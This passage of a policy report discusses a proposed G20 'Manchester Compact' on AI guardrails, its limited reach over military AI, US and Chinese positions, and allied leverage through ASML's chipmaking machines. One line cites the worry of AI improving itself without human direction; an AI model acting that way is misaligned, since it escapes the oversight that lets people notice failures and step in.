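On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

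- AI should do what people want, and they should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. This concern is close to the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, and has much less to do with targeting software. The announcement does not mention military use, and governments rarely count their own armed forces among the bad actors. An army could accept all four guardrails in principle and still keep inspectors away from a model on its air-gapped computers.

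The compact could affect military AI indirectly, because the same companies supply civilians and armies. If OpenAI or Mistral had to let independent experts test a model before release, any military version would probably be based on a better-tested model. Burnham has also promised other countries access to the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The compact is still a proposal, and the institute has not yet published the draft standards it promised to release before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

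The chances of international inspection of AI models depend on the governments that blocked firmer wording in Geneva. The United States called a three-day UN meeting a step towards global governance, so it may well object to international inspectors too. China might accept general principles, as it did in 2023, without letting foreigners examine its models.

### How much the allies matter beside the United States and China

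President Trump describes AI as a race for "global dominance", and American officials see China as the rival. The United States and China own most of the world's computing power. If France, Canada and South Korea closed their national programmes, neither superpower would have an obvious reason to slow down. Allied programmes at their present size are therefore unlikely to make the race for the most capable models much worse.

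Allied choices matter more for drones and targeting systems in Europe and East Asia, where the allies are among the main competitors. How many language models they train matters less there than how many weapons they field, how much time they give officers to check a target, and whether a rival can tell what the weapons are for.

Some allies can also influence the superpowers' race directly, through chipmaking equipment rather than their AI developers. ASML, the Dutch company that part-owns Mistral, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. This restriction has affected the race more than any allied language model has. It has slowed Chinese chipmakers, but it has also given Beijing a stronger reason to build a chip industry that no other country can cut off.
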